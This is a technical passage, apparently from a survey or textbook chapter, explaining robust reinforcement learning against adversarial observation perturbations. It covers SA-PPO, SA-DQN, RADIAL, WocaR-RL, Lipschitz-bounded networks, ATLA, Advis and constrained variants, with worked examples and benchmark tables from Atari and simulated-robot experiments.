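These results concern policies that look only at the current observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, found that memory can help. Their agent had to cross a grid with traps to reach a target, and the adversary could shift its reported position by one cell. The ordinary optimal policy, which they computed exactly and without a neural network, repeatedly walked into a trap. A controller with eight memory states earned close to the full reward against the same adversary. Because the optimal policy's weakness came from its strategy rather than from network errors, making a network smoother would not necessarily have fixed it.

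### From a bound to a penalty for PPO

Although the best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues could still limit how much a given policy loses. Their Theorem 5 measures changes in the action distribution by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, as the policy similarity metric does:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

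$$\alpha = 2r_{\max} + \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward.

The proof uses the fact that an agent under attack behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy, $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. Earlier work bounded the difference in value between two policies whose action distributions are close. The rewards under the two policies differ slightly at each step, and the states they visit also diverge. This divergence accumulates over time, so the constant grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

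With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects this to 20,000. No value can then fall by more than 200, so the theorem is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01. It is exact when the distance is zero, as in the coin toss. For most trained agents, the theorem gives a reason to keep the action distribution steady, but no useful guarantee.

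In continuous control, a PPO agent usually draws its action from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the same for every observation. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the KL divergence, which limits it from above:

$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

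Suppose a Gaussian policy has a one-dimensional action with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the worst allowed observation shifts its mean by 0.2. The KL divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2/0.5)^2 = 0.08$, so the total variation distance is at most 0.2. The actual distance is about 0.16.

The resulting method, SA-PPO, adds the largest divergence at each visited state to PPO's loss, with weight $\kappa$:

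$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

The theorem takes a maximum over both states and observations, but the penalty takes a maximum only over observations and sums over the states in the training data. A state that the agent rarely visits therefore adds little to the sum, however easily a small change to the observation could alter the agent's action there. DrAC, the augmentation method for PPO, has almost the same KL term but draws the altered observation at random. This makes its penalty average-case, and replacing the random draw with a maximum would make it worst-case.

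SA-PPO leaves the training of the value network unchanged. For DDPG, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each observation, the corresponding penalty is the largest distance an allowed observation can move the action.

### The hinge penalty for DQN

A DQN agent takes the highest-valued action, so its total variation distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. A quantity that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. SA-DQN therefore penalises the margin by which another action can overtake the agent's current favourite, $a^*(s)$:

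$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q(\hat s,a;\theta) - Q(\hat s,a^*(s);\theta)\big],\; -c\right\}$$

The small positive constant $c$ is a safety margin. The penalty is a hinge, so it becomes flat and stops affecting training once the favourite leads by at least $c$ at every allowed observation.

Suppose the observation is a single number $s$, the action values are $Q_1 = 1 + 2s$ and $Q_2 = 1.2 - s$, and the true observation is $s = 0.2$. Action 1 has the higher value, and lowering $s$ reduces its lead, so the worst allowed observation is the lowest one.

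| Observation | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | Lead of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the truth) | 1.40 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 (worst case at radius 0.1) | 1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 (worst case at radius 0.15) | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.05 |

At a radius of 0.1, action 1 still has the higher value, by 0.1. If $c$ is 0.05, the hinge is flat and training doesn't change either value. At a radius of 0.15, action 2 has the higher value by 0.05, so the gradient raises $Q_1$ and lowers $Q_2$ at $s = 0.05$ until action 1 has the higher value there too. The preferred action changes from 1 to 2 at a radius of about 0.133.

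The penalty protects the action the network currently prefers, even if that action is wrong. A strong penalty early in training could therefore make mistakes harder to correct. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained without the penalty for the first quarter of the steps, then raised the radius gradually from zero.

### Searching for the worst observation or bounding it

Both penalties contain a maximum over all allowed observations, which the algorithm has to estimate at every update. One way is to start from the true observation and take small steps in the direction that increases the penalty fastest, returning to $B(s)$ whenever a step leaves it. This search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), works for DQN. It fails for PPO at the first step, because the divergence of a distribution from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero as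 well. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \text{proj}_{B(s)}\left(\hat s_k + \eta\, \nabla_{\hat s_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s_k)\big) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is standard normal noise, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The search took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius. It can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, and the penalty may be small even when the search has missed a more harmful observation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the original code implements SGLD incorrectly and that later codebases inherited the error. The published SGLD results therefore come from a different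 search than the one in the formula.

Convex relaxation gives an upper bound instead. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit's graph is a bent line. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle between it and the straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxed one can output anything from 0 to 0.5. The triangle contains every real output, so the relaxed network's maximum can't be lower than the real one, and it is much easier to compute. Minimising it therefore lowers an upper bound on the true maximum. However, the error introduced by the relaxation builds up from layer to layer, so the bound can end up far too high.

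The fastest relaxation, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest possible output of each unit. Suppose $Q_2$ in the earlier example were $0.8 + s$. At a radius of 0.15, $Q_1$ lies between 1.10 and 1.70 and $Q_2$ between 0.85 and 1.15. These intervals overlap, so the bounds don't rule out action 2 having the higher value. But $Q_1$ exceeds $Q_2$ by at least 0.25 at every observation within that radius, because both values are lowest at the same point. Training with bounds this loose is often unstable, so Zhang and colleagues used a tighter relaxation that takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. On one graphics processor, an Atari agent took about 15 hours to train with vanilla DQN, 40 with gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation.

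### Atari results from 2020

Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 6 million frames and attacked them with ten PGD steps at a radius of 1/255. They compared SA-DQN with vanilla DQN and with naive adversarial training, which attacks the agent's observations on half the frames and otherwise leaves the algorithm unchanged.

| Game and condition | Vanilla DQN | Naive adversarial training | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
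|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, nominal | 21.0 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, attacked | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway, nominal | 34.0 | 25.4 | 33.9 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, attacked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist, nominal | 1,308 | 1,126 | 1,245 | 1,235 |
| BankHeist, attacked | 56 | 9 | 1,006 | 1,232 |

Under attack, the vanilla agents played very badly in all three games. SA-DQN with gradient search kept its full score in Pong and 81% of its unattacked score in BankHeist, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation kept nearly all of its score. Without an attack, SA-DQN scored as well as the vanilla agent in Pong, about 5% lower in BankHeist, and 12% lower in Freeway with convex relaxation. Increasing the attack from ten steps to 50 did not further reduce the scores of the agents trained with convex relaxation.

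Convex relaxation can also prove that an action is safe. If the upper bound on every other action's lead over the chosen one is below zero, no allowed observation can change the agent's choice. The researchers could certify every action of the convex agent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. When every action in an episode has a certificate, the return from that starting point is certain too. If some actions lack certificates, bounding the return requires following every combination of possible actions. Twenty uncertified steps with two possible actions each give about a million trajectories. The researchers could not certify any action of the gradient-search agent in Pong, although it never lost a point under attack. A missing certificate may therefore reflect a loose bound rather than a real weakness.

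### Simulated robots and naive adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues used five attacks on simulated robots. One of them, the maximal action difference attack, searches for the observation that changes the action distribution most. SA-PPO is trained to minimise this same quantity, so surviving the attack is fairly weak evidence of robustness. The robust Sarsa attack is more independent of the training objective. It learns a separate Q-function for the finished agent, with a term that keeps the function smooth, then searches for the observation that leads to the lowest-valued action. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the SA-PPO agent trained with convex relaxation scored 3,443 under the first attack but only 1,236 under the second. The table gives nominal returns and the lowest mean return under any of the five attacks.

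| Task and condition | Vanilla PPO | Naive adversarial training | SA-PPO, gradient search | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, nominal | 3,168 | 174 | 3,523 | 3,704 |
| Hopper, attacked | 734 | 42 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, nominal | 4,620 | −11 | 4,912 | 4,487 |
| Walker2d, attacked | 914 | −12 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, nominal | 5,271 | 234 | 6,624 | 6,401 |
| Humanoid, attacked | 884 | 98 | 6,074 | 4,690 |

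Naive adversarial training cut the nominal return on Hopper from 3,168 to 174, and its agents did worse under attack than vanilla agents. This is likely because an agent attacked during training acts on false observations and falls over early, so it collects little good behaviour to learn from. SA-PPO collects its data on true observations and uses false ones only to compute the penalty, much as selective noise injection suspends dropout while the agent acts. The training attack was also a poor fit for PPO because it searched for observations that resemble a bad situation, which do not necessarily provoke a bad action.

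The collapse in nominal return may depend on training details. Zhang and colleagues (2021) again trained PPO agents on Hopper under this kind of attack, and the typical agent had a nominal return of 2,755. It was still less robust than vanilla PPO, scoring 291 under the strongest attack, compared with 636 for vanilla PPO. There is therefore stronger evidence that the method failed to protect the agent on Hopper than that it ruins ordinary performance.

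### The gain on Humanoid

The penalty raised the return on Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624 even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of agent at least 15 times to rule out luck, and the SA-PPO runs were consistently better. Poor tuning of the baseline doesn't easily explain the gain either. The published PPO settings reached only about 2,000 on Humanoid, so they tuned the learning rates for vanilla PPO and then used the same rates for SA-PPO.

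Humanoid has 376 sensor readings, far more than Hopper's 11, so a network has more irrelevant details it could react to. The penalty discourages such reactions, as other smoothing regularisers do. The plain L2 penalty that Liu and colleagues tested also raised PPO's return on Humanoid, without any search for a worst observation. Zhang and colleagues did not test a penalty on random nearby observations, so it is unclear whether their gain depends on choosing the worst one.

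### Learned attacks and the price of the penalty

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack using the fact that the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP when the agent's policy is fixed. They trained a second PPO agent to solve this MDP, with the first agent's losses as its reward. This adversary plans ahead and needs no access to the first agent's network. It made vanilla agents run backwards on the four-legged Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

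| Task | PPO, nominal | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, nominal | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,028 |

SA-PPO did better than PPO under attack on every task, but it lost a quarter of the nominal return on Ant and half on HalfCheetah. The Humanoid gain therefore doesn't carry over to every task, even with the same algorithm and penalty. The two HalfCheetah agents resemble policies A and B in the opening example of averages and minima. SA-PPO loses 3,485 points in ordinary episodes and gains 3,688 in attacked ones, so vanilla PPO has the higher mean unless about 49% or more of episodes are attacked.

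The attacked scores in the table are also only upper limits on the true worst-case score. Andam and colleagues later tested the penalty against 2,328 attackers per agent. Theorem 5 doesn't usefully limit how much lower the true worst case could be. For the SA-PPO agent trained with convex relaxation on Hopper, Zhang and colleagues computed an upper bound of 0.12 on the KL divergence, compared with 32 for vanilla PPO. This much smaller bound still allows a total variation distance of 0.25, about 25 times the level below which the theorem limits the loss.

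Raising the weight $\kappa$ doesn't remove the remaining weakness. On Hopper, the largest weight in the 2021 tests cut the nominal return to 1,436, and none of the weights made SA-PPO as robust as agents that had trained against a learned adversary. A smooth network can still follow a fragile strategy, as the grid example showed without using a network. The penalty worked best when combined with other methods. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues used it with a learned adversary and a policy with memory, and the agent reached a nominal return of 6,157 and a return of 4,806 under the strongest attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes agents that train with the SA-PPO penalty, attacked inputs and a second smoothness term that covers ordinary nearby observations as well as the worst one.

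## Bounds on Q-values and learned worst-case values

The SA penalty for PPO keeps the agent's action distribution steady regardless of how much a change of action would lower the return. A small steering error adds the same amount to the penalty on an open road as beside a cliff. Most of the methods below also use value estimates, so that training concentrates on the errors that lower the return most. As before, the adversary may replace each observation with any other within a radius $\epsilon$.

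### Overlapping Q-value intervals

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which works with Q-learning, PPO and the actor-critic algorithm A3C. For a Q-network, RADIAL computes a lower bound $\underline{Q}(s,y)$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}(s,y)$ on the value of each action $y$ over all allowed observations. If $a$ is the action the agent took in state $s$, the loss is

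$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\,\cdot\,\max\big\{0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big\}\Big]$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) = \max\{0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\}$$

The second factor is the overlap between the two intervals plus a margin. It reaches zero when the lowest possible value of $a$ exceeds the highest possible value of $y$ by half the gap between their ordinary values. The first factor weights the overlap by what the agent would lose by taking $y$ instead of $a$, so an overlap between two equally good actions adds nothing.

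In the earlier example, $Q_1 = 1 + 2s$, $Q_2 = 0.8 + s$, the true observation is 0.2 and the radius is 0.15. The intervals, 1.10–1.70 and 0.85–1.15, overlap by 0.05, although action 1 has the higher value at every allowed observation. The values at the true observation are 1.4 and 1.0, so the margin is 0.2. The second factor is therefore 0.25, and the loss is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$.

The SA hinge, if computed exactly with a small safety margin, would be flat here. RADIAL still changes the network, because it can lower its loss by making both values less sensitive to $s$. If both slopes were halved and the values at $s = 0.2$ stayed the same, the intervals would be 1.25–1.55 and 0.925–1.075, and the loss would drop to 0.01. Loose bounds therefore make RADIAL smooth the Q-function more than needed to protect the choice of action, which could weaken reactions that the agent needs.

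The PPO version of RADIAL works with action probabilities. Each recorded action has an advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than the agent's average action. If the advantage is positive, RADIAL replaces the action's probability in the PPO loss with the lowest value the bounds allow, and if it is negative, with the highest. Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and false observations can move the mean to any value between 0.2 and 0.6. If action 0.5 has a positive advantage, the worst mean is 0.2, which makes the action 15% less likely. If it has a negative advantage, the worst mean is 0.5, which makes the action 2% more likely.

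Oikarinen and colleagues also proposed a quick estimate of the worst-case return. At each step of a test episode, the agent takes the lowest-valued action that the bounds can't rule out. This avoids following every combination of uncertified actions. However, the estimate can miss an attack that does little harm at first but more later, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

### A separate value for the worst case

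Even with a smooth network, an agent can choose a risky plan. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both earn the same return without an adversary, but on the second route a slight error is disastrous. Their method, WocaR-RL, learns a second Q-function, $\underline{Q}^\pi$, which estimates the agent's return if an adversary attacks every later observation. (The underline here marks a worst-case return, whereas in RADIAL it marks a bound on the network's output.) Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ be the set of actions that some allowed observation could make the agent take in state $s'$. The target is

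$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}^\pi(s',a')$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and three actions in the next state have worst-case values of 6, 4 and −10. If the adversary can make the agent take only the first or second action, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. The third action would give a target of −8, but it is excluded because no allowed observation would make the agent take it.

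Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the agent's exact worst-case value. The method needs no attacks, because rewards and next states come from ordinary transitions and the adversary affects the update only through the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$. Convex relaxation gives a set that contains every action the adversary can trigger and perhaps some that it can't, so the solution is then a lower bound on the worst-case value. That guarantee doesn't extend to the trained network, which only approximates the solution. Andam and colleagues found that the published code computes the set at a radius of 0.01 for every robot, whereas the usual attacks have radii of 0.05 to 0.15.

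WocaR-RL adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One favours actions with high worst-case values. The other is the SA penalty, multiplied in each state by a weight:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the agent's next move hardly matters. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the method's robustness on HalfCheetah to this weight, but Andam and colleagues report that the published code omits it.

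On Atari, Liang and colleagues used a radius of 3/255, three times the radius used in the previous section's tests. The table gives mean scores without an attack and under two attacks. MinBest lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. PA-AD trains a second agent to choose which action the attack should make the first agent take, then searches for an observation that leads to that action.

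| Agent | Pong, nominal | Pong, MinBest | Pong, PA-AD | BankHeist, nominal | BankHeist, MinBest | BankHeist, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 | 1,308 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-RL | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,045 | 754 |

The three robust agents perform similarly under MinBest. Under PA-AD, which plans ahead, WocaR-RL does clearly better than the others in BankHeist, as expected if a long-term worst-case value helps. Its lead over SA-DQN in Pong is no larger than the variation between episodes. On the same hardware, training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR-RL.

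### Limits on sensitivity everywhere

All of these losses act only at states in the training data. A designer can instead build a limit into the network that holds for every input. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and the spectral norm of $W$ is the largest factor by which the multiplication can stretch a vector. ReLU units don't add any stretching, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network. For example, three layers with a spectral norm of 3 each give a constant of 27. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm, which reduces this constant to 1. Weight decay also keeps the weights small, but it doesn't set a strict limit on their size.

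A Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without a search. If the best action's Q-value is $\Delta$ above the next highest, and no Q-value can change by more than $L$ times the size of the perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than $\Delta/(2L)$ can change the agent's choice. In the earlier example, the steeper slope is 2 and the lead is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.1. Separate intervals for the two actions certify any radius below 0.133, and the true limit is 0.4. The Lipschitz bound is the loosest of the three because it applies the steeper slope to both actions and ignores that their Q-values move together.

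The bound on the output also depends on how the perturbation is measured. Spectral norms bound the change in a network's output relative to the Euclidean length of the change in its input. If every one of DQN's 28,224 input pixels changes by 1/255, the input change has a Euclidean length of 0.66, so the output of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could change by up to 0.66. If the constant of 1 applied instead to the largest change in any one pixel, the output could change by at most 0.004. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use this second measure in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations via ℓ∞ Lipschitz Policy Networks*.

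A limit that holds everywhere also applies in states where the agent should react sharply to small changes. In Pong, the agent loses a point when it misses the ball, so a ball just within reach and one just out of reach can have very different values. A network with a low Lipschitz constant has to give them similar values. RADIAL and WocaR-RL can allow steep slopes outside the perturbation radius of the states in the data.

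### Training on attacked episodes

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), by Zhang and colleagues, exposes the agent to actual attacks. It first freezes the agent and trains an adversary against it, using the learned attack from the previous section. It then freezes the adversary and trains the agent on new episodes in which the agent acts on false observations, and repeats both phases.

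The SA penalty smooths the network but does not directly correct a fragile strategy. ATLA can also change the strategy, because training under attack reduces the agent's reward for walking past traps. An older form of adversarial training failed to protect agents on Hopper, but its attacks were relatively weak.

The adversary needs its own experience, and its problem may be harder than the agent's. On HalfCheetah, it must choose a change to all 17 sensor readings, while the agent controls only six motors. PA-ATLA, a later version, trains with the PA-AD attack, in which the adversary chooses only six target motor commands for the agent. According to Liang and colleagues, both versions roughly double the computation and the number of samples.

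Agents can also adapt to the particular adversary they train with. Liang and colleagues describe a PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d that earns a high return under attack by hopping on one leg, which they think may be a sign of overfitting to the attacker. Their WocaR-RL agent lowers its body instead. Andam and colleagues later reported results on the same task supporting this suspicion about PA-ATLA. The strongest attackers of the kind it had trained with cut its return from 5,781 to 3,737, while the best attacker using robust Sarsa, an older attack, cut it to 1,624.

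### Estimating the worst case from ordinary episodes

Advis, which Andam and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the attacked return from episodes that the agent has already collected without an attack. It uses importance sampling, which reweights each episode by how much more or less likely it would be under another policy. Here the other policy is the worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, with the same worst-case probabilities as RADIAL:

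$$\hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t^i|s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i|s_t^i)}\right) R_i$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the $N$ episodes, and $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. RADIAL treats each step separately, whereas Advis multiplies the ratios, so the effects of attacks on successive steps accumulate.

The multiplication also makes the estimate unstable. In the Gaussian example, a good action became 15% less likely, a ratio of 0.85. Ten such steps give an episode a weight of 0.2, and 100 steps give it a weight of about one ten-millionth. Suppose two episodes with returns of 100 and 20 have weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The formula gives $(20 + 12)/2 = 16$, which is lower than both returns. Dividing by the total weight of 0.8 instead gives 40. This estimator is slightly biased but varies less. The best estimator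 in the tests combined it with weights that include only the steps up to each reward. Andam and colleagues also use short stretches of episodes and raise the radius gradually.

The estimate is not exactly the return under any real attack. Each probability in $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ comes from whichever observation is worst for that action, so a single false observation may not produce all of them, and they may not add up to one. The researchers tried three losses based on the estimate. One maximises the estimated worst-case return, one minimises the squared difference between the ordinary and worst-case returns, and one penalises the difference only when the worst-case return is lower. The best loss depended on the task.

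### A common bound

In a second paper from September 2026, Andam and colleagues derive, for each of three losses (the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR-RL), a bound on the damage an attack can do. They treat the agent under its strongest adversary as a second policy, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$. An earlier theorem bounds the difference in expected discounted return, $J(\pi)$, between any two policies, and its bound contains an arbitrary function of the state. Setting this function to zero gives the SA bound, setting it to the ordinary value function gives the RADIAL bound, and setting it to the negative of the worst-case value function gives the WocaR-RL bound.

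$$\text{SA:}\quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \alpha \bar{D}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$$\text{RADIAL:}\quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \alpha_A \bar{D}, \qquad \alpha_A = \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$$\text{WocaR-RL:}\quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^\pi_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + 2\alpha \bar{D}$$

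Here $\bar{D}$ is the total variation distance between the ordinary and the attacked action distributions, averaged over the states that the unattacked agent visits. $A^\pi$ is the advantage, $A_{\max}$ its largest magnitude, and $A^\pi_{\text{wc}}$ the advantage when an adversary attacks all later observations. In the RADIAL bound, the first term measures how much worse than average the actions taken under attack are, and the second accounts for the different states those actions lead to. All three bounds contain $\bar{D}$, which the SA penalty reduces. Andam and colleagues argue that this explains why adding the SA penalty to the other losses makes agents more robust.

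The argument is sound for RADIAL but weak for WocaR-RL. The first term of the WocaR-RL bound equals $-(J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}))$ by a standard identity that the paper also uses. Moving that term to the left and dividing by two gives the SA bound again, so the third bound gives no evidence about the merits of WocaR-RL's own loss.

Another theorem in the paper supports that loss better. When an agent changes its policy, its return under attack can't fall if the new actions have a high enough worst-case advantage under the old policy. The advantage required depends on how far attacks can shift the new policy and how far the new policy has moved from the old one. An agent that picks actions with high worst-case values may therefore still become less robust if its network is sensitive to small changes.

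Andam and colleagues correct the first term in the constant of the 2020 bound. This term, $2r_{\max}$, covers the immediate loss of reward from a changed action. Since this loss can recur at every step, the term should be $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The correction raises the constant by only 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$, but from 182 to 200 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

A small example shows that the original bound can fail. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state until it makes a mistake, and −1 per step from then on. It makes the mistake only under attack, with a 1% chance at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attack lowers the agent's value in the good state from 10 to 8.165, a loss of 1.835. The original bound allows a loss of at most 1.82, and the corrected bound allows a loss of up to 2.

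The new SA bound also replaces the maximum distance over all states with the average over visited states, which matches what the penalty computes during training.

### Tuning the penalty weight during training

Designers usually choose the weight of a robustness penalty by training many agents with different weights. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the damage from attacks and let the algorithm adjust the weight. The limit $\Delta_{\max}$ is a fraction $\eta$ of the current return, for example 20%. If $C$ is the bound on the damage from the SA or RADIAL formula, the weight $\lambda$ changes after each batch of episodes:

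$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta_{\max})\}$$

With a step size $\nu$ of 0.001, a bound of 14 and a limit of 10, the weight increases by 0.004. If the bound falls below the limit, the weight decreases. The resulting methods are RaC-SA and RaC-Radial. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires that the worst-case return never fall from one policy to the next and uses a worst-case advantage like WocaR-RL's.

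The bounds are so loose that the limit may rarely be met. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, so a 20% limit is at most 20 times that reward. The constant in the SA bound is 20,000 times the largest reward, so the average total variation distance would have to fall below 0.001 to meet the limit. Otherwise, the weight would tend to rise until it reached a cap, which the researchers had to choose. They also searched over the step size $\nu$ and tried three values of $\eta$. The method replaces one setting with several others, although it may be less sensitive to them.

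A stricter limit did not always make agents more robust. Under robust Sarsa attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 with a limit of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. A limit of 20% gave the most consistent results across tasks.

### Tests against 2,328 attackers

Both papers by Andam and colleagues test agents on three simulated robots against the same large set of attackers. For each method and task, the researchers trained 432 robust Sarsa attackers, 600 learned adversaries of the kind in ATLA, and 1,296 PA-AD attackers, with different settings and random seeds. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers. The table gives the return without an attack, the return against the strongest attacker, and the training time in hours. The returns are means over the middle half of 1,000 episodes. Every agent trained for 2 million steps and used the same small network.

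| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 | 2.2 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 | 2.4 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 | 2.5 |
| WocaR-RL without SA penalty | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 | 2.5 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 | 2.8 |
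| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 | 2.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 | 4.6 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 | 1.7 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 | 2.5 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 | 3.0 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 | 3.2 |

Adding the SA penalty raised the return under attack of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task, with the largest effect on WocaR-RL. On HalfCheetah, attacks cut WocaR-RL's return from 5,666 to −89 without the penalty, but only from 4,786 to 4,397 with it. A likely reason is that a sensitive network lets the adversary trigger almost any action, so the worst-case value is low whatever the agent does and gives little guidance about which action to choose. The published WocaR-RL method always included the penalty,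 but Liang and colleagues had also tested a version without it and found that it did better than the ATLA methods on Hopper. In the new test, that version scored well below ATLA and slightly below PA-ATLA on the same task. The new test used more attackers and different code, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

The SA penalty alone was not enough either. On Walker2d, its agent's return fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack. The 2020 study, which used a different implementation and weaker attacks, had reported an attacked return of at least 2,076 on this task. RADIAL also lost three quarters of its return on Hopper and more than four fifths on Walker2d against the new attackers. Oikarinen and colleagues had tested their robots only with the maximal action difference attack, which doesn't plan ahead.

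RaC-SA had the highest attacked return on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial the highest on Walker2d. On Hopper, Advis came first with 1,569 and RaC-Radial second with 1,487, a difference well within the spread between episodes. RaC-Radial's returns on Walker2d also varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 1,300. For each method, the researchers reported the agent that did best under attack among the settings they tried. They tried more settings for the constrained methods than for the SA penalty, which may account for part of the difference.

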